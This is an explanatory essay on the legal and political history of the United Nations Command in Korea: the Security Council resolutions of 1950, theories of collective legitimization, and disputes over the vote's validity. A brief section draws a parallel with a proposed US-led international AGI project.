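# The United Nations Command in Korea: an international mandate under one state's command

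## What the United Nations Command is and how it began

The United Nations Command (UNC) is a multinational military command in South Korea. It dates from July 1950, when the UN Security Council recommended that states helping South Korea against a North Korean invasion place their forces under a single American headquarters. Eighteen states belong to it. Its commander in 2026, General Xavier Brunson of the US Army, also heads the American forces in Korea and a separate US-South Korean command. Yi (2026) reports in *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps* that the UNC operates under the direction of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers. Neither the Security Council nor the UN Secretariat has operational control of it, according to the same report.

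The United Nations Command is based on a mandate, a text in which an international body authorizes or recommends an action and names who may carry it out. In Korea, the United States directs the force and is the commanding state. The other states that supply troops, money or facilities are the contributing states.

### The Security Council and the forces it never received

Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and promise to carry out its decisions. China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the others for two-year terms. In 1950 the Council had eleven members, and any decision on matters other than procedure needed seven votes, including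 those of the permanent members. A permanent member can veto such a decision by voting against it, however large the majority in favour. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* records the later change to fifteen members and nine votes.

Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which covers the use of force, the Security Council may recommend measures or decide on them once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Members must carry out the Council's decisions but are free to ignore its recommendations. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications, and Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces.

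The Charter provided for the Council to have troops for this purpose. In Article 43, every member undertook to make forces and facilities available on the Council's call, under agreements that would fix their numbers, types, readiness and location. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would provide "strategic direction". Under Article 44, before calling on a state without a seat for troops, the Council had to invite it to take part in decisions about their use. The Charter did not settle who would command these troops in the field, and left that for members to decide later.

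The Military Staff Committee delivered a plan for Article 43 forces in April 1947, but the terms were never agreed. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of the article's use in practice, shows where the talks failed. Four of the permanent members wanted each of the five to make a "comparable" overall contribution, with freedom to differ in the mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in both strength and composition, with exceptions only by special decision of the Council. The Committee had also split over when forces should withdraw. The Soviet text required them to go home within thirty to ninety days of finishing their task, unless the Council decided otherwise, while the other four preferred withdrawal "as soon as possible", at a time the Council would fix. The Council failed to agree on contributions, broke off discussion on 15 July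 1947 before reaching the dispute over withdrawal, and did not take the plan up again. No state has signed an Article 43 agreement, and in 1997 the Council removed the item from its list of pending business, according to a later United Nations record.

In June 1950 the Security Council could declare that a state had broken the peace, but it had no soldiers of its own, so any force would have to come from willing governments.

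### From invasion to mandate, 25 June to 7 July 1950

North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Korean states, at 4 a.m. on 25 June 1950. It was 3 p.m. on 24 June in Washington, according to the US Army's official history (Korean War Online's *The Communist Challenge*). The State Department received its first message from John Muccio, the American ambassador in Seoul, at 9:26 that evening. Muccio judged the attack "an all-out offensive", according to another Army history (Korean War Online's *The United States and the United Nations React*). At 3 a.m. the next day, the American diplomat Ernest Gross telephoned the UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, and asked for an immediate meeting of the Security Council (U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*). The Council met and adopted Resolution 82 shortly before 6 p.m., little more than a day after the invasion began,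 according to the U.S. State Department.

In *Security Council resolution 82 (1950)*, the Council determined that the attack was a breach of the peace. It called for an end to the fighting, told North Korea to pull back to the 38th parallel, and asked a UN commission already in Korea to observe the withdrawal. It called on all member states to "render every assistance to the United Nations" in carrying out the resolution. The text does not mention military help to South Korea.

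President Harry Truman nonetheless cited the call for assistance two days later, in a statement of 27 June 1950 reproduced by the Truman Library. He announced that American air and sea forces would give South Korea's troops "cover and support". In the same statement, he ordered the US Seventh Fleet to prevent an attack on Formosa (Taiwan), strengthened American forces in the Philippines and sped up military aid to the French in Indochina. Resolution 82 mentions none of those places. Truman did not mention ground troops, which he committed three days later.

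Reporters had the statement around midday, and the Council met only that afternoon, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives. The UN commission had reported that North Korea had neither stopped fighting nor withdrawn. At the meeting, the Council adopted Resolution 83, which recommended that members give South Korea whatever help was needed to "repel the armed attack" and "restore international peace and security in the area". The United States had therefore decided to fight before the Council recommended military help, if only by hours, which left the Council in a weak position to set terms.

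A contributing state also put forces under American direction before the Council recommended that arrangement to all contributing states. On 28 June, nine days before the recommendation, Britain offered part of its fleet, and Washington told the ships to report to Vice Admiral Joy, the American naval commander in the Far East (Korean War Online's *Bolstering the Forces*).

The recommendation came on 7 July, in Resolution 84. Seven votes had been secure before the meeting opened, according to the Army history on Korean War Online. The next day Truman named General Douglas MacArthur as commander, in another statement that the Truman Library holds. The official record of the UN Security Council (1950) gives the votes on all three resolutions:

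| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 25 June | 9 | 0 | Yugoslavia | Soviet Union (absent) |
| 83 | 27 June | 7 | Yugoslavia | none | Egypt, India; Soviet Union (absent) |
| 84 | 7 July | 7 | 0 | Egypt, India, Yugoslavia | Soviet Union (absent) |

A resolution needed at least seven votes to pass, so either of the last two would have failed with one fewer supporter. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council and cast no veto.

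### Resolution 84, paragraph by paragraph

*Security Council resolution 84 (1950)* fits on one page and consists of a preamble and six numbered paragraphs. The preamble repeats the finding of a breach of the peace and the recommendation of 27 June. That recommendation includes the operation's objective, in words carried over from Resolution 83: to repel the attack and restore peace and security in the area.

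Paragraphs 1 and 2 create no powers or duties. In paragraph 1 the Council "welcomes" the support that governments and peoples have given its two earlier resolutions, and restates the objective as helping South Korea defend itself and so restoring peace and security in the area. In paragraph 2 it "notes" that members have sent the United Nations offers of assistance.

In paragraph 3, the core of the resolution, the Council "recommends" that members providing forces or other help make them available to "a unified command under the United States of America". A unified command is a single headquarters directing the forces of several states. Because this is a recommendation, no state had to send troops, and a state that did send them had no Charter duty to accept American command. The name "United Nations Command" does not appear in the resolution. The Council placed the headquarters under a state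 rather than a named officer or a UN organ, so the American government stands between the Council and the general in the field.

In paragraph 4, the Council "requests the United States to designate the commander". It kept no right to approve or dismiss the commander.

The verb "authorizes" appears only once in the resolution, in paragraph 5, which allows the unified command to fly the UN flag "at its discretion", alongside the flags of the participating nations, "in the course of operations against North Korean forces". Of anything in the six paragraphs, that last phrase comes closest to an express limit, but it restricts only the use of the flag, not the conduct of the war. MacArthur soon lost the discretion over the flag, as Truman's statement of 8 July directed him to use it.

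In paragraph 6, the Council "requests" that the United States provide it with reports "as appropriate" on the course of action under the unified command. It does not specify how often to report or what the reports must contain, and the natural reading is that the United States decides what is appropriate. This loose wording still has effects. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine seriously injured several South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas, and the UNC found that the North had violated the armistice. Sources familiar with the command told Yi that it had no obligation to bring such cases to UN bodies, since it does not operate under UN control.

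The resolution lacks several provisions that a drafter might expect, including an end date and a test for when the task is complete. Even in the failed plan of 1947, both rival versions of the withdrawal article contained some rule for sending the troops home. The resolution creates no oversight body, as the United States had turned down a proposal for a committee, and it gives the Military Staff Committee no role. The Council also did not define the command's powers or specify whether the command could carry the war north of the 38th parallel, govern territory it captured or negotiate a ceasefire. South Korea, which was not then a UN member, appears only as the victim of the attack and the recipient of help.

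The American government filled much of this gap with its own term, "executive agent". According to the Army history on Korean War Online, the resolution made Truman "executive agent for the council", meaning that the United States would carry out the UN's action through its own chain of command. That is a fair description of what happened, but the term is not in the resolution. It also suggests that the Council would give the United States instructions, which the Council had given itself very little means to do.

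The text was short partly because the Council was in a hurry. The North Korean attack was driving the South's army back, and the Council produced the text within two weeks of the invasion. A longer document, with a committee and a timetable, would have taken more negotiation and might have lost one of the seven votes. But the Council left the gaps in place after the first rush. On 31 July, in Resolution 85, it also made the unified command responsible for working out what relief Korean civilians needed and setting up procedures in the field for providing it. The Council again asked for reports "as appropriate" and set no end date.

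### From the armistice to 2026

The Armistice Agreement of 1953 stopped the fighting without a peace treaty. The UNC has been responsible for enforcing it since, including in the Demilitarized Zone, where the extent of its authority is still disputed. On 7 November 1978 the United States and South Korea set up the Combined Forces Command, an integrated headquarters for the two countries' forces. U.S. Forces Korea describes it as the centre of the warfighting command, with the UNC's member states in support. South Korea's defence thus passed to a body that answers to two governments and has no UN mandate, while the UNC kept responsibility for the armistice and for coordinating help from other states. Germany, which was not part of the wartime coalition, joined the UNC as its eighteenth member on 2 August 2024, according to The National Interest's *Modernizing Korea's United Nations Command*,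 and the number was still eighteen in October 2026.

### Why the case matters for artificial general intelligence

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would have several governments endorse a project and give one of them most of the control. The clearest example is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It calls an AGI project international if several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee it. The proposal would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need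 broader agreement.

Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, because the United States already dominates the field and the likely alternative is an American project with no partners. The United States was in a comparable position in the summer of 1950. It had the ships and aircraft in the region and had begun to use them, and the other governments were choosing between an operation under American command and no UN-endorsed operation of any size.

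The comparison has limits. Forethought's own model is Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications, and building a technology over several years is unlike repelling an invasion. A contributing state can also withdraw a battalion, but it may be unable to recover money and expertise already put into a finished AI system. The drafting problem still applies, because in both cases a group of states lends its name and resources to a capability that one state directs, and has to settle in advance what it gets in return. Korea offers more than seventy years of evidence on what happens when the text does not settle most of those terms.

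A reader can put the same six questions to any mandate of this kind:

1. Who authorized it? Which body voted, under what rule, and did it decide, authorize or merely recommend?
2. Who commands? Does the text name a person, a state or an international organ, and who can replace the commander?
3. What limits the task? Where does the text state the objective, and does a wider objective require a new vote?
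4. Whom must the commanding state consult, and on which decisions?
5. Who answers for it? Who reports to whom, how often, and who bears the cost and the legal responsibility when something goes wrong?
6. Who can end it? Does the mandate lapse on a date, at an event or by a vote, and can the commanding state block that vote?

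## Why a powerful state seeks a mandate, and what it gains

The United States did not need the Security Council's permission to fight in Korea and had begun fighting without waiting for it. It could have continued alone, or with Britain and a few other allies under their own arrangement. It still sought a mandate, even though a state that accepts one gives other governments a claim to be heard.

According to Korean War Online's *A New Confidence*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, American officials had decided before the war to take any military action under the UN's sponsorship, or at least with its approval, if at all possible. They feared that acting alone would alienate friendly governments and might provoke the Soviet Union into all-out war. They also wanted allied troops to share the burden. In the first weeks of the Korean War, they quickly got the UN's approval, but their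 allies were slow to provide troops.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

When people say that a mandate makes an action legitimate, they may mean either of two things. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. By ruling they mean making rules and using penalties or rewards to get others to comply. Polls can measure the belief, but showing that an institution has the right to rule takes an argument from some standard that people with different moral views could accept.

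Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the standard, under which an institution is legitimate if states set it up by lawful procedures, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They give more weight to the consent of democracies, and presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They do not think such consent is enough, because weak states often have little practical choice but to take part, officials at the end of a long chain of delegation have discretion that voters barely control, and the institution's decisions also affect people outside the democracies. They also do not require a worldwide democracy, which they think has no political basis at present.

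Under Buchanan and Keohane's own standard, an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and must not depart flagrantly from its declared procedures and goals. They weigh these conditions together, so an institution can fall short on one and still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough. Since outsiders often cannot check such things directly, Buchanan and Keohane also ask for openness and accountability. Someone must hold the institution to a known standard, have the information to judge it, and be able to penalize it for failure. Outsiders must also be able to challenge those terms, including the choice of who does the judging. Their example is the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but this does little for the people who live with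 its decisions.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about standing institutions, including the Security Council, but a drafter can apply the same tests to a single mandate. Resolution 84 does fairly well on benefit, since nobody was offering another UN-endorsed force in July 1950. It does badly on accountability, since its loose reporting clause sets no standard of performance and no penalty for failure. American commanders did answer to their own president, and Congress held hearings on the war in 1951. The World Bank is in a similar position, since its largest contributor can hold its managers to account and almost nobody else can.

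### How approval works on governments and publics

The political scientist Inis Claude gave this use of the United Nations its usual name, collective legitimization. In *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966), he describes the organisation as a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do. In his view, governments seek this approval because it is useful to them, and they try to deny it to their rivals.

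Claude's definition does not specify the grounds for approval. Brewer (1972), in *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations Concept and Practice*, thought this too loose and confined the term to moral approval, in which an organisation marks an act as right and proper. Brewer also asked why some organisations have more power to legitimize than others. This power depends partly on the audience, since a body that impresses one country may mean little in another. Other things being equal, it also grows with the number of members and with how widely they share influence. The Organization of American States and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had little of this power because people saw each as dominated by one country.

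Neither account explains in detail why a foreign government would behave differently after the approval. Thompson proposes a mechanism based on information in *Coercion Through IOs*, a 2006 article on why powerful states use force through international organisations. Thompson assumes that foreign leaders understand security questions well enough but do not know how far a powerful state means to go. A promise of limited aims does not reassure them, since a state with wide ambitions would make the same promise.

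A state that seeks the Security Council's approval accepts limits and delays. It has to settle on goals it can defend in public, which rules out the most ambitious ones. It has to bargain for votes and wait for the result, and afterwards it acts under the scrutiny of governments that do not share its interests. A state with modest aims can accept these constraints more easily than one that plans to dominate a region. Its willingness to accept them therefore gives foreign leaders some evidence that its aims are modest, and they have less reason to oppose it.

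Few ordinary citizens abroad have reason to study a distant crisis closely, so the endorsement of a body with mixed interests is a good short cut for them. Thompson borrows this point from research on committees of the US Congress. Other legislators can trust a committee's advice more if its members span the chamber's full range of opinion than if they are all enthusiasts. Outsiders learn little from the support of a coalition of willing allies, because it includes only governments that already agree, whereas the Security Council includes rival powers and states from several regions. For the same reason, Thompson expects a regional organisation's approval to carry less weight than the Council's.

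Voeten (2005) offers a different explanation in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*. Since the Gulf War of 1990–91 at the latest, governments have behaved as if failing to win the Council's approval would harm them. Voeten finds this puzzling if the Council's authority comes from law or morality, and proposes that governments and citizens want political reassurance about a war's consequences more than an impartial ruling on it. Approval amounts to an agreement among the major powers that the action is tolerable. When they withhold it, other governments can use the refusal to coordinate resistance.

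Thompson's account implies that the commanding state should accept terms that would hurt a more aggressive state, while Voeten's implies that it should above all obtain the assent of the powers able to resist. The votes of 1950 were weak by Voeten's standard. The Soviet Union was absent from the Council, and when Washington asked it to restrain North Korea, it called South Korea the aggressor. Communist governments denounced the recommendation of 27 June as illegal. The Council's vote showed that seven governments supported the operation, but not that Moscow, whose reaction American officials feared most, would tolerate it.

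A mandate also helps leaders who want to join an operation but need to justify it at home. Thompson names Germany, Japan and Canada among the middle powers that will not intervene without one. A partner can also use a mandate's wording to limit what it joins, as Britain did in 1950. On 28 June the prime minister, Clement Attlee, told the House of Commons that British ships would be "at the disposal of United States authorities on behalf of the Security Council" (Schnabel and Watson, 1998, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, an official American history). Britain stipulated at the same time that its forces would take no part in operations involving Taiwan, which Truman had announced in the same statement as the help for South Korea but which the Council had not endorsed.

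### Evidence from the Gulf and Iraq

Thompson's main test is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United States went back to the Council at every stage. It used force only after twelve resolutions, the last of which, on 29 November, authorized "all necessary means". It had little military reason to do this. Most of the troops and equipment were American, and President George Bush and his national security adviser described the coalition as a considerable burden. Officials said they wanted political advantages. One feared that acting alone would increase anti-American terrorism, and another conceded that the effort to win UN support "did not flow from lofty principles of international unity."

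The United States got a great deal of help. Almost forty countries supplied personnel and more than twenty supplied military equipment. The figures that Thompson collects also show six governments contributing about $53.7 billion between them:

| Contributor | Contribution (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16,839 |
| Kuwait | 16,058 |
| Japan | 10,012 |
| Germany | 6,455 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4,088 |
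| South Korea | 251 |

The Council's mandate explains only part of this funding. More than two thirds of the money came from Kuwait and two of its Gulf neighbours, which had strong reasons to pay for Iraq's defeat with or without a Council vote. Japan's contribution is better evidence of the mandate's effect. Japan was far from the fighting, sent neither troops nor military equipment, and belongs to the group of states that will intervene only with a mandate.

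In 2003, by contrast, the United States sought the Council's endorsement for invading Iraq and failed to get it. It then struggled to find partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction. In January 2003, two thirds of Canadians surveyed said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. That fits the idea that the public uses the UN as a short cut in judging a war. But the poll measured whom Canadians trusted, not how many would have changed their minds about the war after a favourable vote. The 2003 war also differed from the Gulf War in ways unrelated to the Council. In 1990 Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and an American response would probably have attracted more support than the 2003 war with or without the Council's approval.

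In a smaller case, the United States acted alone in 1998 when it bombed a chemical plant in Sudan in a strike aimed at al-Qaeda. A senior White House official told Thompson that the bombing "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". Statements like this are good evidence that American officials thought acting alone harmed the United States and sought mandates to reduce that harm, but weaker evidence of how much mandates reduced it.

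### How Washington presented the Korean War

The American government worked hard to make the operation in Korea look international. Truman told the National Security Council on 29 June that the forces helping South Korea should be "truly representative of the United Nations." On 12 July, five days after Resolution 84, Washington sent MacArthur detailed instructions to avoid any appearance of unilateral American action. "For worldwide political reasons", he was to "emphasize repeatedly" that the operations were in support of the Security Council. He was also to call himself commander of the UN forces wherever practicable, and to draw attention to the activities of other countries' forces whenever the facts justified it. Korean War Online attributes the message to the Department of the Army, while Schnabel and Watson attribute it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both may be right, since the Army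 handled Korean operations on the Chiefs' behalf.

Later instructions went further and required MacArthur to issue his communiqués from the headquarters of the United Nations Command instead of the US Far East Command. He was also to identify American units by nationality, as he did those of other countries, so that they would appear as one part of an international army. But with few exceptions, the officers of the Far East Command took on matching duties in the UN headquarters.

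Reports to the Council served the same purpose. On 13 July the State Department proposed sending one every week, to keep reminding the world that the United States was fighting for the UN and not for itself. The department also wanted to use the reports to remove any doubt that the naval blockade of Korea, which Truman had ordered on 30 June, was legal. It believed that the Council's resolutions of 25 and 27 June justified the blockade, but if the Council's members were told of it and raised no objection, they would tacitly confirm that it was lawful.

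A commanding state can thus draw on a mandate long after the vote by reporting what it has already done and treating silence as consent. Such consent depends on how plainly the state describes its actions. In its first draft for the Council, the department wrote that naval forces were taking "the necessary action" to stop enemy movement by sea, deliberately avoiding the word "blockade". It later withdrew that draft, and the United States submitted a fuller report on 25 July.

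Troops were harder to obtain. On 29 June Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, asked every member what help it could give. Most replied with general approval. India accepted the Council's recommendation but said it would remain neutral, and Denmark promised medical supplies. By mid-July only Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the Netherlands and the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan had made firm offers of forces. Washington declined the Nationalists' 33,000 men, partly for political reasons and partly because it doubted their value and had better uses for the transport.

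None of the accepted offers included infantry, and the secretaries of the US Army, Navy and Air Force lost patience. On 7 July they complained to Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, that "the United Nations character of the Korean operation is not being sufficiently emphasized." They wanted ground troops from Europe, Canada and Asia, especially India, even if only as symbols. Six days later they called for maximum pressure on every UN member. By then American soldiers were retreating from much larger enemy forces, and MacArthur's request had grown from two divisions to more than eight.

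On 14 July Lie sent a new appeal to the fifty-three governments that had expressed support, asking in particular for ground forces. He had worked out the text with Warren Austin, the American ambassador to the UN. It was useful to the United States to have the Secretary-General ask for help in the UN's name. But governments could send him only a friendly letter in reply, as easily as they could send one to Washington, and most did so in the first three weeks.

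### What the commanding state pays

The United States got its mandate without accepting a delay or an oversight committee. By Thompson's reasoning, a mandate obtained on such easy terms should also be less reassuring, because a state with much wider aims could have accepted them. A commanding state that negotiates away such constraints keeps its freedom of action but loses some of the reassurance it wanted the mandate to provide.

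Most of the drawbacks came after the vote, and one was pressure to accept help for the sake of appearances. Truman wanted the United States to take up every offer from a UN member. Johnson asked that as many be accepted as was militarily practicable, and the Joint Chiefs had to decide which units were too weak to accept. On 14 July they warned MacArthur of a popular view in Washington that as many nations as practicable should contribute, and asked him for the smallest size of unit he could use. Schnabel and Watson suspect that the Chiefs feared a flood of small contingents from governments that wanted to show support while committing little. When Johnson asked about seven possible contributors, the Chiefs advised against seeking troops from the Philippines, Italy, Turkey and Saudi Arabia because those four countries needed their forces at home.

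The government also had to consider what Americans expected of other countries. If this was a United Nations war, voters could fairly ask why their own country was supplying all the foreign ground troops. The service secretaries made this point to Johnson on 13 July, and added that Americans would hardly make sacrifices for NATO, the new North Atlantic alliance, while its European members held back.

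Partners expected Washington to listen to their views. Schnabel and Watson observe that a decision could be strategically correct if American forces were fighting alone but a grave error if it alienated countries whose support Washington needed. Allied governments influenced how the United States fought, although the resolution did not require Washington to consult them.

### One state's policy in the world's name

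Critics of such mandates object that they let one state present its own policy as the will of the world. The Korean case supports this objection. Washington told MacArthur to stress the role of the Security Council while making sure that the Council had no direct contact with him. He later told a Senate inquiry that "my connection with the United Nations was largely nominal". The United Nations was hardly neutral either. Brewer describes it in its early years as having a Western majority dominated by the United States, and by Brewer's own argument, approval from such a body should persuade fewer people.

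Brewer also cites evidence that backing the American intervention hurt the UN itself by lowering the standing of collective security, the idea that all members act together against an aggressor. If so, the United States was drawing on a reputation that belonged to every member. The effect on opinion was probably uneven. Brewer repeats a claim, without giving details, that in Japan UN support made the intervention legitimate only to neutralist and pacifist groups. Those groups may have been the least likely to be convinced by an American announcement, in which case the mandate persuaded the people who most needed persuading, though they were a narrow audience.

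The usual reply is that a state has to win the Council's approval and may fail. The Council has turned down the United States several times, and it endorsed neither the Kosovo intervention of 1999 nor the Iraq war of 2003. Even in the friendly Council of 1950, two of the three resolutions passed with exactly the seven votes required. Because the Council can refuse, its approval carries some information, and the need to find enough votes is some check on what a state proposes.

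This reply is persuasive, but it applies less widely than it seems to. The United States and its partners went to war over Kosovo and Iraq without the Council's approval, so a refusal makes an action politically harder but does not prevent it. Governments can refuse only when they are asked to vote, and because the mandate is open-ended, the United States has never had to win the vote of 7 July again.

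## Getting the vote and the legal basis

Governments that object to the UNC still dispute the validity of the UN Security Council's vote of 7 July 1950, citing the Soviet Union's absence and the vote cast for China by the Nationalist government, which had lost the mainland the year before and ruled from Taipei. According to the Council's roll-call, the seven votes in favour came from China, Cuba, Ecuador, France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three members abstained.

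### Why the Soviet seat was empty

The Chinese Communists proclaimed the People's Republic in October 1949, but the Nationalists kept China's seat and veto at the United Nations. In January 1950 the Council rejected a Soviet proposal to exclude the Nationalist delegate. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, then walked out, announcing that Moscow would not recognise any decision in which the Nationalists took part. He stayed away until 1 August.

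It is less clear why Malik did not return in June to veto help for South Korea. Asia Times describes the boycott as a ploy that backfired. Stalin claimed in a letter that August to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, that the absence was deliberate and had helped to entangle the United States in Korea. But he had an obvious motive to present a lost vote as intentional.

The Soviet absence had mattered because, once Malik returned, the Soviet Union could veto Council resolutions on Korea. On 30 November 1950 nine members supported a draft resolution on Korea and only the Soviet Union opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950*. The draft failed, although it received two more votes in favour than Resolution 84 had. By then the United States and its allies had turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 3 November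 the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, asserting that it could act on a breach of the peace when the Council was unable to. *Ending the Korean Armistice Agreement* (Norton, 1997) points out that the Charter contains no explicit basis for that claim either.

### The case against the vote, and the replies

Article 27 of the Charter required a decision like Resolution 84 to have seven votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". On the ordinary meaning of those words, an absent member has not concurred. This reading also fits the purpose of the rule. The great powers accepted a Council that could use force because each of them could veto its decisions, and a majority that acts while one of them is absent bypasses that veto.

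The objection about China's seat rests partly on the vote count. Without the Nationalist vote, Resolution 83, the recommendation of 27 June, and Resolution 84 would each have had only six supporters and failed. Resolution 82, the call for a ceasefire, would still have had enough votes, with eight. But if the seat belonged to the People's Republic, a second permanent member had not concurred in any of the three resolutions.

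North Korea, China and their supporters also argued that the fighting was a civil war, in which foreign armies and the United Nations had no place. Norton, a lawyer who had studied the armistice for the State Department, considers this argument untenable, at least after Chinese troops joined the fighting.

The literal reading of Article 27 on absence had lost ground well before the war. A permanent member that abstains, like one that is absent, does not concur, yet in April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained to let a resolution on Spain pass. The Council came to treat abstention as no bar to a decision. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, endorsed that practice in its advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because the Soviet Union and Britain had abstained on it. The Court answered that Council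 members, particularly the permanent members, had long and consistently accepted voluntary abstention, and that a permanent member wishing to block a resolution had only to vote against it.

The Court was discussing members who attended but abstained. Part of its reasoning also applies to absence, since Malik could have blocked the resolution by attending and voting no. The rest applies less well. An abstaining member has heard a proposal and let it pass, but it is hard to infer consent from the Soviet absence, because the Soviet Union had announced in advance that it would reject whatever the Council decided with the Nationalists present.

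Only a few precedents concern absence itself. In April 1946 the Council adopted a resolution on Iran after the Soviet delegate had walked out of the discussion. In the 1970s the People's Republic of China, by then on the Council, repeatedly declined to take part in votes, including the October 1973 vote to create a peacekeeping force for Sinai. The Council treated those resolutions as valid, but China's delegates were present, so these cases are closer to abstention.

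A better reply comes from Article 28, which requires every Council member to be represented at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can function continuously. If absence counted as a veto, a permanent member could stop the Council from acting by breaking that duty. This argument is an inference, because the Charter does not say that an absent member forfeits its veto.

The Council had considered the Soviet challenge to the Nationalists' hold on China's seat in January and rejected it. The General Assembly gave the seat to Beijing only in October 1971, in a resolution that described the Nationalists as occupying it "unlawfully". That word helps the Soviet case. But if the Nationalist vote never counted, the admission of dozens of states is also open to question, because they joined the United Nations between 1950 and 1971 on the Council's recommendation, with a Nationalist delegate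 voting as China.

The resolution is probably valid, mainly because of Article 28 and the disruption that accepting the objection about China would cause. But no international court has ruled on the Korean resolutions, and the Namibia opinion does not settle the question.

### Recommendation, enforcement or self-defence

Resolution 84 does not cite an article of the Charter. A UNC report that the American ambassador to the UN forwarded in *Letter dated 15 June 1994* (Albright, 1994) places the resolution under Chapter VII. This leaves the specific legal basis largely unsettled, because Chapter VII runs from Article 39 to Article 51 and includes all three provisions on which lawyers might base the operation.

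Article 42 would make the war an enforcement action by the United Nations itself. The Security Council had found a breach of the peace and wanted to restore international peace and security, which is the purpose of Article 42. But the Council did not decide to take military action, and it had no Article 43 forces to take it with. Norton says most observers came to describe the war as "sanctioned by" the United Nations, rather than as an action "of" it, partly because the Charter's procedures were not followed.

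Article 39, which allows the Council to make recommendations once it has found a breach of the peace, fits the wording better. But the Charter generally prohibits force, and whether a mere recommendation can lift that prohibition is debatable. If it can, the Council can let each government decide whether to go to war, which seems at odds with the Charter's aim of centralizing that decision.

Article 51 avoids the problem because it preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence without any vote. It covers the hours after American forces were committed but before the Council recommended military help. The jurists Hans Kelsen and Julius Stone, whose work Norton summarizes, treated the forces in Korea simply as an alliance of national armies using this right. But Article 51 refers to an attack on "a Member of the United Nations", which South Korea was not. Lawyers usually answer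 that customary international law gives non-members the same protection. The participating governments, however, described their operation as collective action against an aggressor the Council had named. Self-defence also justifies repelling an attack more clearly than restoring peace "in the area", and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

The most defensible account combines Articles 51 and 39. Collective self-defence under Article 51 made it lawful to fight for South Korea, and the Council's recommendation under Article 39 added an endorsement, a common command and a flag. On this account, defending South Korea would be legal even if the Soviet objection were correct, but there would be no legal basis for fighting under the UN flag. Governments still argue about the flag and the name.

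### What turns on "recommends"

The participating governments argued that the resolutions deprived states outside the war of their usual right to be neutral and required them to favour the UN side, though a recommendation could not easily create such a duty. The Charter obliges members to assist the United Nations in any action it takes, and to refrain from helping a state against which the organization is taking enforcement action. The legal scholar Leo Gross, writing in 1951, denied that the war was a UN action but still thought the three resolutions obliged members to assist the UN side.

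Most of the conduct that Norton describes fits a weaker reading of the duty to take sides. Several states still exercised neutral rights, and the governments that spoke of this duty avoided enforcing it against the most important states. The United States did not blockade Port Arthur and Dairen, Chinese ports then under Soviet control, because blockading a neutral's port would have given Moscow a cause for war. American allies refused to blockade China for a similar reason. When the General Assembly recommended an arms embargo in May 1951, the UN forces applied the old distinctions between belligerents and neutrals.

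The verb also affects who created the UNC. The Council recommended that states use a unified command, and the United States then set one up. According to Norton, Washington interpreted "unified command" to mean the American government, and created the UNC beneath it as an "international field force". In *Legal Aspects of the UN Presence in Korea* (1972), State Department lawyers Starr and Johnson concluded that the United States could technically remove the UNC from its command structure and still be the unified command. Norton thinks people who confuse the two wrongly take the UNC to be the body named in the resolution, and therefore a UN entity.

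### Is the UNC a United Nations force?

There is a respectable case that the Command is, or at least was, a United Nations body. The Security Council allowed it to use the UN flag, and first used the name "United Nations Command" in Resolution 88, on 8 November 1950, three months after the Soviet Union returned to the Council. The General Assembly referred to "United Nations forces" in Korea in at least three resolutions. Several contributing states made clear they were offering troops to the United Nations. The United States refused to accept Soviet and Chinese diplomatic notes about the war, insisting that these go to the UN. The other side sometimes took the same view. The Soviet Union alleged at the 1954 Geneva conference that the UN was a belligerent, and China did so in a diplomatic note in 1959.

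The UNC has continued to present itself this way. In the report that Albright forwarded, its commander described an important "peace enforcement role" and maintained that both Koreas' entry into the UN in 1991 had not changed the command's status or role. Its reports still reach the Council. Yi notes that a UNC report on North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island became an official UN document in 2011 at the American government's request.

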